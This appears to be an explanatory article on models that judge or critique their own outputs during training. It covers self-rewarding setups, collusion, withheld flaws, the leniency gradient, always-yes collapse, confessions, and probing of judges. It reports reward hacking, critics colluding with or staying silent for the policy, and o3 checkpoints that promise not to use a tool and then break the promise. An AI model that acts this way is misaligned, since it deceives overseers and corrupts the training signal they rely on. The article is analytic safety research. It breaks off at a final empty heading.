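# Conflicts of interest when a model critiques its own outputs during training

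## When does a model end up judging its own outputs during training?

Language models learn part of their behaviour from feedback on their answers. A rater scores the answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind that scored well. People used to do most of the rating, but developers now give much of it to language models, often the model being trained, a copy of it, or a closely related model. This saves money and extends feedback to tasks too hard for hurried human raters, but it also makes the model that wrote an answer, or one very similar, responsible for finding its faults.

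### Training from feedback

One round of such training has four steps. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes several answers to a question. A rater scores or compares them. A rule turns the ratings into one number per answer, the reward. An update then adjusts the policy's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, so that answers with a high reward become more likely. For instance, the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared each answer's reward with the average for answers to the same question, so that answers above the average became more likely and those below it less likely. Under this method, a flaw that the rater overlooks in every answer doesn't lower any answer's reward relative to the others, so the update doesn't correct it.

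In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate some of the model's answers. Because paying people to read every answer would be too expensive, a second model, the reward model, learns to imitate their ratings and then supplies the reward. Training optimizes only for the approval the reward model predicts, which can differ from whether a person short of time would approve the answer and from whether the answer is correct.

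Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how far human approval can drift from correctness. They gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test inputs. After RLHF, approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the programs were hardly more often correct. On the reading task, with a task-specific reward model, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the few simple tests people tended to try. The models were small and the judges hurried, so the size of the effect may differ for a careful expert judging a current model, but the same mechanism can occur whenever a rater cannot check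 everything.

One way to help human evaluators is to give them critiques, which are texts that point out flaws in an answer. A model that writes critiques is called a critic. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) observe that confirming a bug is easier than finding it, and in their experiment people given model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws. Cost is another reason to have models evaluate answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes ranking by AI as much cheaper than human feedback and easier to scale.

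After a model critiques an output, something still has to give the verdict. Sometimes a program can do this by comparing a math answer with the known solution or running tests on code. For open-ended tasks, many developers now use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model checks one by one before a rule combines the results into a reward. A model that gives such scores or verdicts is called a judge. One drawback of rubrics, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is that the reward comes to depend strongly on the quality of the judge.

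### How close is the judge to the policy?

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which models help a user judge other models. The user trains an agent on an easy task, uses it to help evaluate the next agent on a harder task, and repeats the process. To judge a novel, for example, the user could use agents that summarise the plot and check the grammar. The user gives the verdict at every step, but agents do more and more of the work. Leike and colleagues noted that the agents might share weights or be copies of one agent, and they left open whether small mistakes at early steps would grow into large ones later.

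Later arrangements differ in how much the critic and policy share, and most no longer use human verdicts. In the closest arrangement, a single set of weights both writes and scores the answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model write four answers to a prompt, then score each one three times using a five-point marking scheme. They averaged the scores, trained the model to prefer the best answer to the worst, and used the updated model for both jobs in the next round. People supplied examples at the start but gave no verdicts after that. Between the first and third versions, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.94% to 20.44%. Its scores also agreed better with human rankings. Its mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, which Yuan and colleagues took as a sign that the method mostly helps a model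 use knowledge it already has.

Large production models now use this arrangement too. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that the policy network itself acts as the judge on tasks whose answers are hard to check, and that reinforcement learning improves its answering and judging together. The company says that combining the two roles makes scoring robust and greatly reduces the need for human annotation. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an earlier version, in which the model graded open-ended answers by a vote over several of its own judgements. In support, DeepSeek cited V3's accuracy on RewardBench, a public test for judges, which rose from 87.0% to 89.6% with voting. But that test uses answers from other sources, so a high score doesn't measure how V3 judges its own answers.

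Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 also ranks its own answers in pairs against a set of rubrics. Its engineers keep updating the critic on tasks with checkable results, in the hope that accuracy learned there carries over to matters of taste. *AudioRSI* (2026), on a model that reasons about sound, makes the mixture explicit:

total reward = outcome reward + α × self-critique reward

A copy of the policy compares each candidate with the others, and the candidate's average result is its self-critique reward. The factor α sets how much of the total reward comes from these comparisons.

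In a more separated setup, a single model answers and critiques in separate contexts, and someone else gives the verdict. Saunders and colleagues trained one model on both tasks and had a human make the final judgement with access to the critique. They chose joint training deliberately, reasoning that any information about a mistake available to the model when it answers should also be available when it critiques.

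Anthropic's Constitutional AI method removed humans from most of this loop. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked a model to criticise its own reply against a written principle, in the same conversation, and then rewrite it. The rewritten replies became training examples without a human judging each one. In a second stage, a model chose the less harmful of two replies, a preference model learned from those choices, and its scores served as the reward. The method still used human labels for helpfulness, but for harmlessness, about ten principles replaced the tens of thousands of human labels that RLHF typically uses.

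The policy and judge can also be separately trained models derived from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a model's weights. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the policy starts from Qwen3-8B-Base. The judge starts from Qwen3-8B-Instruct, a model of the same size and family, and is trained further using a larger Qwen model. The judge's verdict directly contributes to the reward.

The judge can be an older, frozen version of the policy, which shares the policy's past but no longer changes. *What Is Missing* (2026) compares such a "fixed judge" with a "moving judge", the current policy, for the task of describing what an answer lacks. It hypothesizes that the moving judge gives less stable feedback, because every change in the policy also changes the standard. Earlier product generations can play a similar role to the frozen version. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its model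 Claude in January 2026, it wrote that Claude itself ranks possible responses and that these rankings can be used to train future versions.

The setup furthest from self-judging uses an unrelated model as the judge. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini judges answers from Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, against rubrics written by a DeepSeek model. GPT-4.1-mini's own weights are not being trained.

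Outsiders often cannot tell which of these arrangements a developer used for a given product. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but notes that developers often document the practice only partly.

### What counts as a conflict of interest?

An auditor who owns shares in the firm she audits has a conflict of interest even if her report is honest, because the conflict comes from her position rather than her conduct. The same definition suits a model because it doesn't require guessing the model's motives. A critic has a conflict of interest when its critique can change a reward that training then uses to update the critic's own weights, or can change an outcome that the critic has learned to favour.

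| Arrangement | Example | Who gives the verdict | Can the resulting reward change the critic's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights answers and scores | Yuan and colleagues; *DeepSeek-V4* | The model itself | Yes, at every update |
| One model answers and critiques in separate contexts | Saunders and colleagues | A human | Yes, once training uses the verdicts as rewards |
| Siblings from one checkpoint | *Think-with-Rubrics* | The sibling | Only if the sibling is also in training and its reward depends on the policy's |
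| An older, frozen version | The fixed judge in *What Is Missing* | The frozen version | No |
| An unrelated model | *Rubrics on Trial* | The unrelated model | No |

Whether a "yes" in the last column means that the model is rewarded for leniency depends on credit assignment, the rule that determines which parts of a model's text a given reward reinforces. A critic with a "no" can still be biased. If earlier training rewarded a model for approving answers of a certain style, it keeps that preference when it acts as a judge, whether or not it is frozen. A model might also favour successors that resemble it. This preference is hypothetical, but any model that ranks the responses used to train its successor would have the opportunity to act on it.

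### Three ways for the same review to go wrong

Suppose a policy writes a function for a file-sharing website that should return a file only if it is in the requesting user's own folder. The policy's version checks whether the file's path begins with the folder's path. The user ann has the folder /home/ann, and the function correctly refuses her files in /home/bob. But /home/anna/taxes.pdf also begins with /home/ann, so ann can read anna's tax return. The usual tests pass. A critic reads the function, comments that one variable has a confusing name, and recommends approval.

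The critic may have known about the bug, in the sense that the same model would reveal it if asked another way. For example, if asked in a neutral setting whether ann could ever open anna's files, the model might answer yes and give the path. In that case, the critic's review is an example of withholding, because it leaves out a flaw the critic knew about.

The approval may instead come from a habit that two copies of the model learn together. Suppose, as a simplification, that they take turns as author and reviewer, and both earn reward only when the reviewer approves the code. After enough updates, each copy approves whatever the other writes. This is collusion, in which the policy and critic behave so that both do well by the training signal while the check fails. It can happen without a plan or secret messages. Whether or not the reviewer can spot the bug, its approval no longer depends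 on the code.

The remaining possibility is a shared blind spot, an error that the policy makes and the critic misses for the same reason. Perhaps the model learned to write path checks from thousands of programs that compare beginnings the same way. It would then routinely write the faulty check and fail to flag it when reviewing the code. Rewording the question would not get the critic to mention anna.

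A conflict of interest can explain withholding and collusion, but not a shared blind spot. A critic with a blind spot may have the same conflict of interest as critics that withhold or collude, since its approval may also raise a reward that updates its own weights, but it would miss the bug even if it had nothing to gain. If the developer instead rewarded critics for every real bug they reported, a critic that had been withholding could earn reward by naming the bug, and mutual approval would no longer earn any. A critic with the blind spot would keep approving, at least until it learned something new about file paths, because it approved out of ignorance, not leniency.

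However, the developer sees the same record in all three cases: a flawed function, a remark about a variable name, and an approval. The update is also the same, and it makes the flawed check more likely next time regardless of why the critic didn't mention the flaw. To tell the cases apart, the developer needs evidence from outside the review, such as from planting a bug in advance or asking the critic the same question when its answer has no consequences.

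## When does training reward a critic for staying silent?

Training rewards a critic with a conflict of interest for staying silent only if the answer's reward also reinforces the critique. A developer can train a model to critique its own answers with a reward that doesn't depend on how well those answers score. A developer can also give a critic with separate weights a stake in the answer by rewarding it when the answer succeeds.

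If critiques that omit a flaw receive more reward than critiques that mention it, a model can learn to omit flaws even if it doesn't weigh its options or have any concept of reward.

### A small payoff model

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Take the function that lets ann read anna's tax return, and suppose the critic can see the flaw. If it voices the flaw, it earns a bonus b, and the answer loses its reward, set here at 1. If it stays silent, the answer keeps its reward and the critic receives a share w of it. A human may still find the flaw, with probability d. In that case the answer's reward is gone and the critic pays a penalty c. On average:

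voicing the flaw earns b

staying silent earns w(1 − d) − c·d

Voicing therefore pays when b + c·d > w(1 − d).

Suppose the human finds one flaw in five (d = 0.2), the critic gets full credit for the answer's reward (w = 1), and the penalty is as large as that reward (c = 1). Silence then earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, so voicing a flaw earns more only if the bonus exceeds 0.6. With no bonus, the human would have to find more than half of the flaws for voicing them to earn more than silence. If the human finds only one flaw in fifty, the bonus must exceed 0.96, almost the answer's full reward. Silence therefore earns the most on tasks where people find the fewest flaws themselves, which are the tasks where they most need a critic's help.

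If w is zero, silence brings no reward at best, so any positive bonus makes voicing a criticism more rewarding than staying silent, even if one set of weights writes both the answer and the critique. The value of w depends on which words each reward reinforces. If a model writes an answer and a critique as one text, and a single reward for the answer covers every word, w is 1. If the developer scores the critique separately and applies that score only to the critique's words, w is 0. A zero-sum reward, which gives the critic whatever the answer loses, makes w negative.

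Separate models can have a positive w too. *PROVE* (2026) studies agents that check each other's work, where feedback on the joint outcome rewards both agents for an approval even though neither verified anything. A critic may also have a stake that isn't in any reward formula if its verdicts select the training data for a later model.

The model assumes that someone can tell a real flaw from an invented one. If the developer gives a reward of b for every complaint, the critic also receives it for false alarms.

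### Paying for the critique alone

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) tests the case of w = 0 in a single model. After each answer, a version of GPT-5 Thinking writes a "confession", a report on which instructions the answer met and which it broke. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. That score is used to train only the confession, and the answer's reward stays the same even if the model confesses to cheating. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases.

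*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a weak judge scored both a model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write letters whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became worse at detecting failures as training went on. The model's confessions improved, however, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its failures.

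Barak and colleagues explain the difference by comparing chances of success. On a hard programming task, an honest attempt might pass the tests 10% of the time and a trick 50% of the time, so training favors the trick. In the confession, a lie might still get past the judge 50% of the time, but the judge can easily confirm a true admission because the model can point to the exact line where it cheated. Training favors honesty as long as the judge credits true admissions more often than it accepts false denials.

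That condition is harder to meet on work that nobody can check. A judge that cannot tell whether a proof or a security review is sound also cannot refute the claim that nothing is wrong with it, and may accept that claim almost every time. Setting w to zero removes the critic's reason to protect the answer, but the bonus still has to go to the truthful report. Setting w to zero also does not help when the critic is unaware of the mistake. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as when the model had not realised it had made a mistake.

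### When one set of weights writes and scores

In the self-judging arrangements of Yuan and colleagues or DeepSeek, the policy also supplies the score, so the reward changes as the policy changes. Write π_θ(y | x) for the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer y to prompt x, and R_θ(x, y) for the score that the same model gives that answer on average. Training tries to raise the expected score:

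J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · R_θ(x, y)

The weights θ appear in both factors, so the product rule gives a gradient with two parts. Using the identity ∇π = π · ∇log π, it becomes

∇J(θ) = E[R_θ(x, y) · ∇log π_θ(y | x)] + E[∇R_θ(x, y)]

where E is the average over answers that the model writes. The left-hand part makes high-scoring answers more likely, which improves the answers to the extent that the scores are right. The right-hand part leaves the answers as they are and raises the scores they receive. In other words, it makes the judge more lenient. With a frozen or external judge, R doesn't depend on θ and this part is zero.

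Training code usually treats the score as a constant, a plain number that multiplies the update, and never computes ∇R_θ. This would seem to remove the pressure towards leniency. It doesn't if the update also reinforces the words of the verdict. Suppose the model writes an answer y and then a grade g, which serves as the reward. The ordinary update follows

g · [∇log π_θ(y | x) + ∇log π_θ(g | x, y)]

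Here g is a constant, but the last term makes the grade itself more likely, more strongly for a grade of 1 than for 0.2. Averaged over the grades the model might give, g · ∇log π_θ(g | x, y) equals ∇R_θ(x, y), the part the code appeared to leave out.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested this kind of update on two models with 7 to 8 billion weights. In every self-grading run, the model produced an answer and then a grade between 0 and 1, and the update reinforced both. The grade set the reward in one self-grading condition, and an external measure set it in another. On news summaries, the average grade exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and by about 0.55 when it didn't. With Llama-3.1-8B, the self-assigned reward rose to about 0.95 while measured quality was near 0.05. Measured quality was about 0.20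 for a model trained on the external measure without self-grading.

The external measure was ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary and gives many good summaries a low score. The 0.55 may therefore be due more to ROUGE than to overconfidence. The difference between the two conditions is better evidence, because only the source of the reward changed. Inflation was much smaller, about 0.20, when the task was classifying film reviews, where the right answer is clear.

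Even if a developer leaves the verdict's words out of the update, leniency may still rise, because training on answers changes weights that the model also uses to judge. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) suggests when this is likely. It analyses a related form of training, in which models earn reward for agreeing with their own majority vote. In Ding's theory, each of N problems has its own adjustable inclination towards an answer, and all of them share one further parameter that pushes every answer the same way. Each problem's own inclination gets 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter gets signal from every problem. With enough problems, the shared parameter outweighs the individual inclinations. The self-assigned reward then goes to 1 and accuracy falls, in the extreme until the model gives the same answer to every problem. When Ding removed the shared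 direction from a small Transformer, the network type behind language models, the collapse disappeared, and it came back when Ding restored the direction.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a similar pattern for tricks that fool an automatic checker. When prompts share weights, training amplifies a trick that the checker accepts on many prompts and suppresses one that it accepts on few. Neither work studied critiques, but a habit of saying "yes" raises a self-assigned score on nearly every prompt, so both results suggest that training would amplify it.

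Training can go wrong even when the judge never becomes more lenient. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small Qwen model answer school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, judge its own answers, and train on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Training never reinforced the text of a verdict, but the model's acceptance rate still rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while its true accuracy stayed near 0.20. To test whether the judge or the answers had changed, Zhou showed the answers to a frozen copy of the original judge. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers from early in training and 89% of the wrong answers from later on, so the policy had moved towards mistakes the judge misses.

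When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the inflation did not appear, so the judge's reward caused it. But in a repeat of the experiment with Google's Gemma model, two of five runs showed no inflation. Zhou also deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning, and a model that gets most answers right has fewer wrong ones that the judge could accept.

### Always-yes collapse

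In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied self-judging on instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points and avoiding a certain word. The policy graded its own answers against a rubric of yes-or-no questions, and more "yes" marks meant a higher reward. To measure real progress, they used IFEval, a test of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check.

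Without safeguards, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400. Dash and colleagues call the failure "always-yes collapse". The judge approves nearly every item for nearly every answer, so good and bad answers earn almost the same reward and the policy has nothing to learn from. They attribute the collapse to two causes. The first, "correlated priors", is that the judge starts with the same tendencies as the writer, and so tends to be most overconfident about the answers the model is most likely to write. This would be a problem even if the judge gained nothing from its scores. The second, "gradient coupling", is the conflict of interest in the two-part gradient. Better answers and more lenient scoring both raise the reward, and the objective does not favor either one.

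Their remedy combines four measures:

- **Repeated votes.** The model answers each checklist question several times, and the share of "yes" votes decides the item. This reduces random error in the reward.
- **Gold labels.** The model also trains as a judge on examples with known correct verdicts, which gives it a standard of correctness other than its own approval.
- **Replay.** The judge trains on the policy's recent answers as well. An item counts as a "yes" example if at least 75% of the votes approved it and as a "no" example if at most 37.5% did. Items in between are left out. The labels come from the judge's own votes, so an error that it makes consistently would survive.
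- **A penalty on approval.** When an answer fails its checklist overall, training pushes down the "yes" votes on its items. This opposes leniency directly, but it can also punish a deserved "yes", since an answer may fail one requirement and meet the rest.

The table compares the results with those for other judges. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B are open-weight OpenAI models that served as external judges.

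| Judge during training | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 0 | 73.89% |
| The policy, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| The policy, with gold labels, 3 votes and a strong penalty | 100 | 74.77% |
| The same, with a weaker penalty | 100 | 75.56% |
| Gold labels, 3 votes and replay | 100 | 76.27% |
| Gold labels, 8 votes and replay | 100 | 77.02% |
| The untrained starting model | 200 | 73.83% |
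| GPT-OSS-20B | 500 | 84.20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 | 85.00% |
| A program that checks the rules exactly | 500 | 88.92% |

The safeguarded versions all ended with higher scores than the starting model, but it is hard to say which measure caused the improvement. Each change added between 0.7 and 0.8 points, or about four prompts out of 541. Every version used gold labels, so the labels' contribution is unknown, and they may well have mattered most. The safeguarded runs also lasted only 100 steps, while the 55.1% comes from step 400, so they don't show that the remedy would keep working in longer runs.

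The run with the untrained starting model as judge is evidence against attributing the gap between 77% and 84 or 85% to the conflict of interest alone. This judge's weights were fixed, so it could not become more lenient, and the policy did not collapse. But the policy also learned nothing measurable in 200 steps, whereas a policy judged by GPT-OSS-20B had reached 82.41% by then. Removing the conflict prevented the damage, but progress required a judge that was good at judging. The runs with external judges also had five times as many training steps to reach their final scores.

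Self-judging isn't always this harmful. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights trained using its own judgements on open-ended medical, scientific and research questions. On four benchmarks, it did about as well as when much larger models judged it. Shared weights make collapse possible, but whether it happens depends on the task and on how the judge's output is used in the update.

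### When test results pay both roles

A developer with access to ground truth can stop a model from raising its own reward through generous verdicts. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to write programs and to compare them in pairs. Test results determined the reward for both jobs. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. The judge gave each program a score v between 0 and 1, and its reward depended on how close v was to the test result y. The judge's scores did not affect the program's reward, so w was zero. Singh and colleagues still had to prevent two kinds of collapse.

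In the "Safe Bet Collapse", the judge gives every program a score of 0.5. Suppose the reward for each program were 1 − |v − y|, where v is the judge's score and y is the correct score, either 0 or 1. If the judge cannot tell good programs from bad ones and sees equal numbers of both, every score earns 0.5 on average, and a score of 0.5 earns it every time. The reward then provides no incentive to commit to a verdict, and a noncommittal score is as uninformative as a critic's silence. Singh and colleagues solved this by rewarding only scores within 0.2 of the correct one. A score of 0.5 now earns nothing, while a confident guess is still rewarded half the time.

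In the "Empty Solution Loop", the judge instead reports every flaw correctly, but its reward makes the programs worse. If the judge trains on pairs of wrong programs, it earns reward most easily when they are obviously wrong. The same model writes the programs, so it may drift towards empty ones that are trivial to judge. To prevent this, Singh and colleagues trained the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program. With both fixes in place, the model's solve rate on three coding benchmarks was 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points higher than that of a model trained only to write programs. The model achieved this even before using its judging skill to choose among attempts.

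When the same model writes and critiques answers, a bonus for finding flaws can reward it for producing flaws that are easy to find. Increasing the critic's reward is safe only if the answers keep a strong reward of their own.

### Critics that follow their grader

In the cases so far, updates reinforce a habit, and the model need not represent the reward. Training can also produce a more general strategy, in which the model works out what its grader rewards and does that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking, defined as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Such a model is hard to recognise because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, it acts just like a model that cares about the developers' wishes.

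Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then got a programming task that required an editing tool they had to promise a supervisor not to use.

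They applied the method to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regards a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, and decided to make the promise and break it. In a second test, which tempted the models to falsify reports, the gap between the two conditions also widened from the early checkpoint to the late one.

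Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a version whose training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had taught it to tamper with its coding tests. They varied which of two equivalent ways of building a list the grader supposedly preferred. This shifted the original model's choices by 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew only from 2 to 15 points. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes from a single run. Training on invented documents may also change more than the intended belief.

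None of these experiments used a critic, but they are relevant to how one would behave. Whether a reward-seeking critic stays silent depends on what it believes its grader rewards. If it believes the grader rewards confirmed bugs, it has reason to search harder than a critic with a mild tendency to be honest, and to report that ann can open anna's files. If it believes the grader rewards code that passes review, it has reason to approve the same function. The payoff model covers both cases, except that b, w, c and d are now what the critic believes those values to be. Its behaviour can therefore change from one setting to the next without further training.

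The same critic might also report some flaws in a review and omit others. Suppose the grader rewards only flaws that it can confirm by running a test, and penalizes claims that it cannot confirm. The critic would then report a crash that anyone can reproduce and leave out a subtle security hole that the grader would probably dismiss. It could build an excellent record on the flaws people know how to verify while staying silent about the others.

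## Does a model say everything it knows about the flaws in its own answers?

To tell whether a critic withheld a flaw or didn't know about it, a developer needs evidence of what the critic knew. Saunders and colleagues proposed a way to look for such evidence in 2022. Their models were weak by today's standards, but their measure and the difficulties they ran into are still a useful starting point.

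### Eight critiques beside a summary

The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. In one experiment, paid labellers read a summary and as much of the text as they needed, and wrote down every flaw they noticed. They worked alone in one condition, while in the other they also saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by the model's own estimate of their helpfulness, and could adopt one with a click. Labellers found about 50% more flaws with the critiques.

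Some summaries came from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw in them. Labellers found the hidden flaw in 27% of cases without help and in 45% with model-written critiques. Other summaries came from the same model that wrote the critiques. Labellers criticised 54% of these without help and 78% with it. Because the model's critiques might have led labellers to make invalid complaints, the people who wrote the misleading summaries checked the labellers' complaints about those summaries. They accepted 73% of the unassisted complaints and 71% of the assisted ones, which suggests that the improvement was real. Still, the largest gain was in minor errors, and labellers with help missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

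The rise from 54% to 78% means the model could name faults in its own summaries that readers had overlooked. Larger models' summaries were harder to fault, yet their critiques of those summaries were helpful more often. The same weights produced both the summaries and the critiques, so it is hard to attribute the flaws left out of the critiques to the critic knowing less than the writer.

### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

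To find out whether the model left out flaws it knew about, Saunders and colleagues compared three of its abilities by the quality of the answers each one yields.

1. **Generator (G).** The model writes one answer. G is the average quality of such answers.
2. **Discriminator (D).** The model writes two answers and gives, for each, the probability that it contains a flaw. The researchers keep the answer with the lower probability, and D is the average quality of the answers they keep.
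3. **Critique (C).** The model writes two answers and a critique of each. A human decides whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is. The researchers keep the answer with the less severe valid critique, and C is the average quality of those.

The discriminator-critique gap is D − C. It is positive when the model's yes-or-no score separates good answers from bad ones better than its critiques do.

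Take an invented example in which half of a model's answers are correct. Among pairs of answers, a quarter contain two correct ones, a quarter contain two wrong ones, and half contain one of each. G is 50%, and a perfect choice within each pair would reach 75%. Suppose the discriminator picks the correct answer in 80% of the mixed pairs:

D = 25% + 0.8 × 50% = 65%

Now suppose that the critic names the real flaw in only one wrong answer out of five, and that the human rejects every complaint about a correct answer. In mixed pairs, the critiques settle the choice 20% of the time and leave a coin toss the other 80%, so they pick the correct answer in 60% of cases:

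C = 25% + 0.6 × 50% = 55%

The gap is 10 percentage points. In this example, the model often scores the correct answer higher even though its critique gives the human no reason to prefer that answer.

Saunders and colleagues measured the gap on summaries and on synthetic tasks, where a program with access to the solution took the human's place.

| Task | What a valid critique names | Gap |
|---|---|---|
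| Summarising one aspect of a text | Any real shortcoming | Positive |
| 3-SAT: choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause of a logical formula holds | A clause that doesn't hold | Positive |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| RACE: multiple-choice questions about a text | A wrongly answered question and its correct answer | Negative |

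On summaries, the gap was about the same for small and large models. It may have shrunk with model size on most of the synthetic tasks, but it grew with size on RACE. Greater capability therefore did not clearly narrow the gap.

### Why critiques can beat the discriminator

A negative gap seems paradoxical because it suggests that a model can describe flaws better than it can detect them. Saunders and colleagues favour the explanation that the critic gets help from whoever checks its critiques. For example, a critic that cannot tell correct sums from wrong ones might always object to the digit it finds most doubtful, and happen to be right for a quarter of the wrong sums. The checker rejects every objection to a correct sum. When a pair contains one correct sum and one wrong one, the critiques identify the correct sum in 25% of cases, and guessing gets half of the remaining 75% right, for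 a total of 62.5%. A discriminator that is equally unable to tell them apart gets 50%, because nobody corrects its guesses.

They didn't test this explanation, and they expected the effect to fade as models learn to predict which critiques a human will accept. They also thought writing a critique might help a model work out whether an answer is wrong. Either way, a gap of zero doesn't prove a model reports everything it can detect, since the checker's help may be hiding omissions.

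### What does a positive gap prove?

A positive gap shows that the model's score contains information about an answer's quality that its critiques don't convey. This information need not be about a particular flaw. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a discriminator that recognises a labeller's writing style and has learned that this labeller's summaries tend to be poor. A low score for such a summary would be justified, but it wouldn't be based on a flaw that a critique could describe.

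"Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators" reports that models may have knowledge they "cannot or do not articulate". This could happen for three reasons. The model may be unable to state the flaw because it has only a statistical hint of it. It may be able to state the flaw but never have learned to. The paper's summary critic learned by imitating critiques that labellers had written, so it was unlikely to raise a point that no labeller would have raised. Or the model may be withholding the flaw. Better examples, or a reward for valid critiques, should fix a lack of training. They would not by themselves fix an inability, and they would stop withholding only if they outweighed whatever incentive the model had to stay silent.

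The 3-SAT result shows that a positive gap can appear without any withholding. A clause that doesn't hold is easy to state in one line. The model had also been trained to imitate 50,000 example critiques, each naming such a clause, and this training didn't reward silence. The most plausible remaining explanation is that the model could often tell an assignment was wrong but couldn't find the clause that failed.

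For summaries, part of the gap came from asking the model for only one critique. Humans who saw eight critiques of each answer chose better than humans who saw one, though apparently still not as well as the discriminator. In a related test, the largest model distinguished honest summaries from misleading ones more reliably by scoring them directly than by rating its own best critique, and sampling more critiques did not seem likely to close the difference.

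A judge can also notice a flaw but have no place to record it on its scoring form. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that monitored customer transactions in a commercial product. The judge's rubric had three headings, and 15 of the 30 confirmed patterns of faulty behaviour fitted under none of them, including failures of safety and of keeping track of the transaction.

### Correct judgments inside wrong verdicts

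The discriminator's score is itself an output, and a model may contain information that the score doesn't reflect. Researchers look for this information with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as whether an answer is correct, from a model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Training the probe doesn't change the model's weights.

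*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) applied probes to 64 open-weight judges across 14 datasets. The most striking results come from the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the more polished of two answers is the worse one. The verdicts of 50 judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while probes on the same judges' activations agreed with them 84.6% of the time.

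A probe could do well by learning that shorter answers usually win, since always picking the shorter answer scores 79.9%. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. The probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. So the activations contained some information about which answer was better, but much of the original advantage came from surface features.

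Elsewhere the effect was smaller or absent. A simpler probe beat the judges' raw verdicts on all eight benchmarks of paired answers, by 11.7 percentage points on average. But part of this gain is available without a probe, by showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging its verdicts, which cancels a preference for the first or second position. The probe did slightly worse than these averaged verdicts on two benchmarks. Its gains were largest where answer length alone predicted the human labels. When judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, the probes gave no advantage. Many developers use this format for training on open-ended tasks, but the test covered only two sets of answers in Indian languages, with 80 human scores each.

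Mukherjee and Sitaram have evidence that a probe can decode the preferred answer from a judge's activations, and that changing the activations can change the verdict. They have no evidence that the judge used the decoded information in reaching its verdict, and they avoid saying that these judges know the right verdict but fail to give it. They also found that removing a judge's length bias alone left its agreement with humans unchanged, which counts against the idea that the bias was masking a correct verdict.

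A probe has another advantage over the judge, because it learns from human labels what the benchmark counts as good. In a comparison on four judges, training a probe on 256 labels raised accuracy on LLMBar from 43.7% to 77.4%, and lightly fine-tuning the judges on the same labels raised it to 88.1%. Both methods could exploit answer length, so not all of the gain is better judgment. Still, the judges could learn to output better verdicts from a few hundred examples, which fits a lack of training better than a deep inability. On JudgeBench, where length doesn't indicate which answer is better, neither method helped.

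### When the right answer never comes out

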